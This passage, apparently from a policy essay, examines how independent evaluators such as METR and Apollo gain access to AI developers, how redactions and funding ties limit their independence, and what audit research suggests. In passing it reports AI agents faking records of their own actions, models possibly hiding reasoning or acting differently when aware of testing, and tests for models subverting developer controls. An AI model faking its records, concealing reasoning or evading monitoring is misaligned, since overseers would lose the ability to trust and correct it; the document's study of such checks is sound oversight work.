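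Stopping evaluators from carrying ideas between companies is harder. METR works inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI, and someone who has learned how one company fixed a training problem can't forget it when working with the other. Cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not take a job with a competitor, help when individuals change employers but not when one organisation serves two rivals at once. METR could assign separate teams to each company, but with so small a staff, this would make it much less flexible.

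Some precautions also make the evaluation worse. A common security rule is to give people only the information they need for their task, but evaluators looking for unknown problems can't say in advance what they will need, and they can't request a document they don't know exists. Staff may also say little if the developer supervises every conversation. A default of openness, with written reasons for each refusal, seems a better compromise than a short list of permitted files, because readers can then at least learn what the evaluators asked for. Transluce has secured part of this, since it is allowed to publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions on them.

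Embedded assessments also take up employees' time, though a developer can limit this by appointing one liaison and reusing standard contracts. Developers may also resist because they worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal. That worry is hardly an argument against an outside check, which has little value if it can't uncover such things.

### What evaluators do with access

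After the September pledges, the think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to make sure that the results of the new access are useful. Commenting on METR's arrival at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

METR had about as much access as any outsider has had to a frontier developer when it assessed how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Yet METR wrote that much of the most informative evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic then redacted most of that evidence, so readers can't interpret it themselves.

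One remedy is to decide in advance what the access should establish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI takes this form. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use.

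To test that claim, Apollo needs records of nearly all internal use and a way to find rare attempts among an enormous number of ordinary tasks. It also needs to know how often its search misses an attempt. Finding nothing in a million transcripts would be reassuring if the same search had caught 98 of 100 fake attempts planted as a test, but much less so if it had caught 40.

The Hugging Face investigators used AI models to search their transcripts for places where agents had faked the record of their own actions. The search found 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases the team already knew about, including one by the agent that started the main message board. Because the investigators had the transcripts, they could discover that the search was unreliable and report 96 as a minimum.

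## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Evaluators who read a developer's internal records usually agree to keep them confidential, so they can't publish everything they learn. Anthropic withholds some of its safety information from the public for security and commercial reasons, but shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then depends on the evaluators' judgement and on which evidence the company lets them publish.

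### One finding, from the notes to the public page

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the two organisations worked together, so a reader can follow a single finding from start to finish.

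Anthropic's argument relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That claim would be weaker if training had penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, because the model might then have learned to leave them out. METR therefore wanted to know whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

METR and Anthropic had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. From 20 August, a small team at METR could read the draft and discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared channel, but at first the team couldn't share the material with the rest of METR.

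METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic initially answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it finished, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

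METR then drafted its review, and Anthropic revised parts of its own report to reflect METR's findings. The non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to check METR's text before publication. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaks of confidential information and wouldn't try to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text.

In the published review, METR wrote that there had been training pressure "to a limited extent", citing answers from Anthropic that it couldn't publish. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much pressure there had been or check METR's description of it. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic had published some information in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, about how it addressed the issue.

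This finding survived fairly well, but a company or the evaluator can remove or soften a finding at several points. Confidentiality rules restrict evaluators before they draft anything. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers involved in its evaluation see its answers. It tells staff not to comment on developers using non-public information, and warns them that even confirming that METR *lacks* access to something can reveal a secret. These are sensible precautions for an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets, but they leave staff with almost no way to make a worrying discovery public except through METR's official reports.

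A company has more control when an evaluator's results appear in the company's own document. In September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement and could presumably have refused approval, but readers can't see which sentences Anthropic changed, if any.

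A company can also fix a problem before the evaluator's review is published. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original criticisms. That is a good use of a review, but readers saw a better report than Anthropic had written on its own. For two later reports, METR published one review of the text it first received and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first review.

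### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's terms have varied a good deal between three pieces of work.

| Work | What the company controlled | What METR disclosed about redactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | Redactions in its own report; in 2025, also a check of METR's review for leaks | In 2025, what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were good and which removals mattered |
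| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redactions of its own non-public information, and whether to stay in the project | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| Assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redactions of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, whether findings depended on it, and which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss |

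For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were convincing, whether it had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether anything hidden affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of training and data filtering, differences between models, and the state of internal research. Anthropic had marked each one in the text.

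METR thought the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were those about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from earlier models to Opus 4, and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. METR recommended a public summary of the missing information. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate and readers didn't see it, but readers knew it existed and which part of the argument depended on it.

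In March 2026, METR published its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, after again reading an unredacted version. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and it suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident.

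The strongest evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism is a critique that METR published in May. Anthropic had argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

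METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. This review counts against the idea that a company's control over information stops evaluators from embarrassing it. But METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was very low, so the review doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

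Anthropic revised the report after receiving the criticism, and METR assessed the revision in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR expected the public version to match the revision in content, and promised another review if any differences materially affected its opinions. It had also seen a non-public supplement with the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR could therefore criticise the survey's framing in more detail than its readers could check.

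### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR had more editorial freedom with the Frontier Risk Report, which covers the danger of AI agents running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the companies had a right to approve that text, although METR had needed such approval for some earlier work. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information they suggested.

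However, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, even after reading METR's private report and disliking it. If six companies had joined such a project and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, readers would have seen a report on four fairly careful companies and might have taken it as typical of the industry. METR doesn't suggest that any company left, but readers can't rule it out from the list of participants.

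Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It made that judgement itself, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

METR was also cautious without anyone ordering it to be. It disclosed that its need for good relations with developers influenced the silent exit option and its fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

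METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships with companies, which are most likely to influence borderline decisions. Readers may have lost very little, since any careful author drops claims they can't defend. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that METR needs the companies more than they need to be evaluated. Readers know about the omissions only because METR volunteered the information, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more, but they still don't know what the missing claims were.

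### The November 2026 redactions

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had the deepest access of the three and the most damaging redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

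METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's approach to such work, set out on 14 October, gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might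 stop research from accelerating further. METR reported finding no such bottleneck, so readers can't check the analysis behind a rather important negative result.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. This argument has some force, since someone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly shouldn't want every company to learn how Anthropic sped up. It would be a much weaker reason to hide how well a company monitors its agents, because competitors who copied good monitoring would become safer. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which of them a safety concern alone would have justified. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing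 it, whereas in 2025 it could tell readers that it found the company's reasons sound.

The same project exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had published. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

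A person who reads only "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5. Even if the statement was true, it is a good example of selective disclosure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

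No outside reader could have found this discrepancy in the public report. METR found it because it had read both versions, and Anthropic let it publish the comparison. This is a real benefit of confidential access, despite the heavy redactions in the main assessment.

### Possible remedies

**At a minimum, a company should have no veto over an evaluator's conclusions**, because an evaluator that can't publish unwelcome ones isn't much use to the public. METR had this freedom in both the Frontier Risk Report and the November assessment. But the November assessment also shows that a company without a veto can still remove the evidence others would need to check a conclusion. The rule also doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing not to draw a conclusion because it wants to be invited back.

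Evaluators should have a duty to state whether redactions removed important evidence. They can usually do so without revealing the evidence, so the duty would place almost no burden on companies. METR negotiated a right to make this statement, but a duty would be better because an evaluator keener than METR to please its clients might never use the right. The evaluator would still have to judge which redactions were important, so it should also describe what kind of information is missing and which conclusion depends on it, as METR did in 2025 and tried to do in November.

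**Tiered reports.** Different readers could receive different amounts of detail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority would license to assess AI systems. The assessed company and the authority overseeing IVOs would get the full report, including confidential information. A regulator or court would also get it if the company needed to correct something. Businesses that use the system would receive the findings relevant to them, and standards bodies would receive anonymous patterns from many assessments. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations.

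Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has that kind of entitlement to the November evidence. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if that was the only way to get the report, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version. If the committee or Congress obtained it, their own experts could check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods.

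Tiered reporting risks giving the public less information than it gets now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators published only a high-level verdict, she argues, outsiders could hardly tell whether they had investigated well, and companies could more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Publication also helps developers learn from each other, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

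Cotra's example of good practice is the Hugging Face investigation. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, even though METR withheld its prompts and code. The November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of this standard. A public statement with a result and a list of limitations could fall even further short. It therefore seems worthwhile to add confidential tiers to published evidence, but rather dangerous to let them replace it.

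At present, companies decide for themselves whether they may hide a passage. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to make binding decisions when a company refuses an evaluator's request for information. The company could offer an alternative, as online platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act when researchers ask for their data. A panel of other evaluators would examine disputed findings, and any unresolved dispute would stay on the record. Companies would not be allowed to suppress material findings.

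The same authority could settle disputes about redactions. It might read the passage, ask the company what harm publication would do, and order a less revealing substitute, such as a range in place of an exact figure. Anthropic's 2025 summary of its computing estimate was a voluntary compromise of roughly this kind. An arbiter would need technical expertise, strong security and the legal power to enforce its decisions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that such institutions are only beginning to form. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official designation as IVOs, but it doesn't require any developer to use one.

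They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company can't get a clean report by withholding records from evaluators. That wouldn't have solved the November problem, because METR had a great deal of evidence that readers lacked.

### What a reader can infer when the evidence is hidden

Readers can best start with the evaluator's statement about redactions, which can indicate whether important evidence is missing. If none is, they can judge the conclusion by the published evidence, and a serious flaw in that evidence is a good reason to doubt the conclusion. But when the most informative evidence is missing, a critic who finds a flaw in the published part can't tell whether the conclusion still holds.

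The public case for the November estimate relied heavily on a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. Brinsa reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only those results could reasonably suspect that research had hardly accelerated. METR's overall estimate was about 2, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Because 2 is so close to 1.9, the unpublished evidence probably did more to make METR confident that the speedup was real and caused by AI than to change the size of the estimate. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

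Hidden evidence isn't necessarily more alarming than published evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible, but METR also found that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way. He notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which supports the conclusion because evidence that changes a sceptical evaluator's mind is usually stronger than evidence that confirms what the evaluator already believed. However, the team wasn't unanimous.

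Publication is stronger evidence of an evaluator's freedom when the company would have wanted to stop the finding. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the November conclusions. Its chief executive had already cited AI's growing role in building AI when he called for a slowdown, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a report of rapid progress wasn't obviously bad for it. The publication of that headline finding is therefore weak evidence of METR's freedom. METR's findings that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and miscounted its own survey are much better evidence, because Anthropic gained nothing from either.

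Published criticism generally deserves more weight than the absence of criticism. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies, finds serious faults at five and has two of those findings redacted. The three reports that still describe a fault are as reliable as the evaluator's work, but two of the seven that describe none, or nearly 30%, omit a serious fault the evaluator found.

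## How money and personal ties affect independence

An evaluator may leave out a criticism without any developer asking it to, as METR did with a few unflattering claims in its Frontier Risk Report. The pressure comes from what the evaluator needs or hopes for.

Direct payment is the most familiar source of pressure. Suppose a testing firm earns a third of its income from one developer. The firm may favour that developer without being asked. Its staff may rerun every alarming result three times to look for a mistake, and accept reassuring results straight away. Each of these decisions is defensible, but over fifty tests their combined effect will be to make the model look safer than it is.

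An evaluator that refuses fees from a developer may still need the developer's free computing credits or early access to its models, or do other business with it. If losing the credits would halve the evaluator's testing, the evaluator has a reason to prefer the milder of two plausible readings of the evidence.

Donors can shape results even if they never see a draft. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that evaluators' funding comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. A donor who fears that people will lose control of AI will pay for tests of that danger. If most of the money comes from such donors, there will be little evidence on other subjects, such as children's use of chatbots, however honest the evaluators are.

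Shared careers, friendships and beliefs are the hardest influences to notice. Someone who used to work with a developer's safety staff may find their explanations easy to accept and believe this reflects good judgement.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

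The scheme had sensible rules. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. They inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements.

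The sample was all 473 plants that qualified in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
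- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Towards the end, engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%. Compared with the repeated measurements, they also reported pollution levels 50 to 70% higher than the other auditors did.

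Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's work under each set, so the new rules hadn't just attracted more honest auditors. This matters for AI because arguments about evaluators are often about whether particular people are trustworthy.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

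Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so they can't say what central payment would have achieved alone. They argue that the parts support each other. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Some of the design would be hard to copy in AI. The engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days later. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test if the developer keeps the checkpoint, but can't re-measure a judgement such as "the risk is low". Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, far more than there are frontier AI evaluators. Its regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas most AI developers can simply decline an evaluation.

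Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. False reporting is probably much rarer among AI evaluators, who often publish under their own names for readers who look for mistakes. But certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification all failed in Gujarat while factories chose and paid their auditors, which is a reason to doubt that similar rules would be enough for AI.

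### How evaluators pay for their work

METR gets most of its funding from donations and accepts no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its supporters include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU AI Office. Its funding policy is strict, but METR still uses free tokens from developers and needs their permission to see anything confidential.

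SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no funding for others. It discloses in every public report whether the company paid, and it never accepts payment that depends on the result. Charging only for costs reduces the temptation to please a client, but a team that pays its salaries this way still needs more paid assessments.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a commercial evaluator, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so losing this contract wouldn't threaten it, but the two companies have a larger relationship to protect. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to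 use it.

Side business of this kind has corrupted an audit before. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. Accenture has the same kind of incentive, though nothing suggests that it has done anything similar.

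Evaluators need to earn a living, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for paying them fairly, as larger and older industries do. Apollo also sells a product, so a developer it evaluates could become a customer. Refusing all commercial income would remove that conflict of interest, but it would leave Apollo dependent on its donors.

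Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests, depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It asks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Publishing all this lets readers judge the ties, but Epoch was less open about its most famous test.

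### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems so hard that the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's agreement had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

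Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't prove cheating, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power then. But OpenAI's December score was much less convincing than it would have been if the company had never seen the answers.

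Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, and it now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Earlier disclosure would have warned readers, though they would still have had to trust a verbal promise. To detect whether models have trained on its shared tasks, SecureBio keeps other tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on the two sets. If a model scores 70% on the shared tasks and 45% on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the shared tasks in training.

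### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI developers. Critics quickly attacked METR's ties to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of the movement's members and donors have long seen AI as a possible threat to human survival. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top companies.

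Gyges made the fullest case, starting from METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR had also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. Gyges also counts the free tokens as payment, since tokens are the main thing developers sell. This is hard to dispute, because the Hugging Face investigation alone used tokens worth an estimated $400,000.

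The financial connection is less direct. According to Gyges, the main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but points to a $10 million grant from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

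Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, claims that Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of these groups, holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7 billion. Bass exaggerates in concluding that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", because a foundation's shares aren't wages from Anthropic, and METR's public list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures. The financial incentive could still matter. If the figure is right, a report that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation more than $70 million, about as much as METR raised from all its donors in six months. This is a bigger concern for organisations that get most of their income from Good Ventures than for METR.

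Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. The investigator therefore wasn't married to a board member at the time, but this timing doesn't show whether the appointment was already under discussion, which is also relevant to the investigator's independence.

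METR's best defence against its critics is its record. METR (2026) rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic risk report, and in November it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold the company set for itself. The biases that critics allege would also push METR in opposite directions, since friendships at Anthropic might make it too reassuring about the company, while beliefs common in effective altruism might make it too alarmed about AI.

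Bass reconciles the two by arguing that alarm is good for Anthropic because it draws attention to its models and could bring regulation that suits the company. That is possible, but the theory is hard to test if alarming and reassuring reports both count as evidence for it.

Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. METR had already said that it did not audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Nine days after Gyges, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, warned that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science is so immature. Both statements make METR look candid, but they support Gyges's view that it can't do a regulator's job.

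In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) focuses more on the overall structure than on anyone's motives. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator had a name like "Cleaner Futures". He also quotes METR's test for a conflict of interest, which is whether full details would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment.

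By that test, some of METR's ties seem to matter, but how much depends on the evidence it can publish. Its staff's friendships hardly matter when METR reports a calculation that others can repeat, but they matter far more for its heavily redacted November assessment of research at Anthropic.

### Standards and conflict-of-interest rules

Evaluators have started to write their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The developer being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts and complete a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. SecureBio's version also gives the evaluator control over its methods and analysis, and requires a statement on whether any redactions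 affect the conclusions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tests the AEF-1 standard with a story about a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

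The checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but it doesn't cover jobs they recently left or hope to get. One of METR's evaluators on the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question was "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

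These are gaps in the checklist, but AEF-1 also contains the general duty to disclose conflicts. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR's readers could find out about them. However, the evaluator decides what is relevant under a general duty, so one less scrupulous than METR could answer every question on the checklist truthfully without mentioning a job offer.

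Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly own shares. The same rule could reasonably cover anyone negotiating a job with the company, since a team can usually replace one person. Barring everyone who has recently worked for a developer would be a much greater loss, because they include many of the people who understand its systems. American heart associations have a useful compromise for their medical guidelines, in which an expert with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

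Ties to a competitor can bias an evaluator against the company it assesses. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar it from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake might have no effect, but readers of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI should know about it.

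The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is stricter about money. The signatories ask that frontier developers neither own nor govern embedded evaluators, that they have no other significant commercial business with them, and that pay not depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to publish their methods and terms, to have access similar to that of senior staff, and to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. Many signatories run or work for evaluators, so they would gain from wider demand for their services, but several of these conditions would also lose them business.

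METR easily meets the conditions on ownership and payment. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic looks incompatible with the condition on other commercial work, unless someone can argue that the business isn't significant. Under Anthropic's own definition of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably meet that definition. A rule about financial dependence alone would therefore miss a company that can afford to lose a client but strongly wants to keep it.

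Banning pay that depends on the findings is a necessary but fairly weak safeguard. A developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire a different evaluator the next year, and in Gujarat the hope of repeat business was one of the auditors' main reasons for leniency. Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, much as American law restricts consulting by financial auditors for their clients. That would address the conflict of interest from side business, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

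### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Pooled funding is meant to stop AI developers from choosing their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's evaluation market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous.

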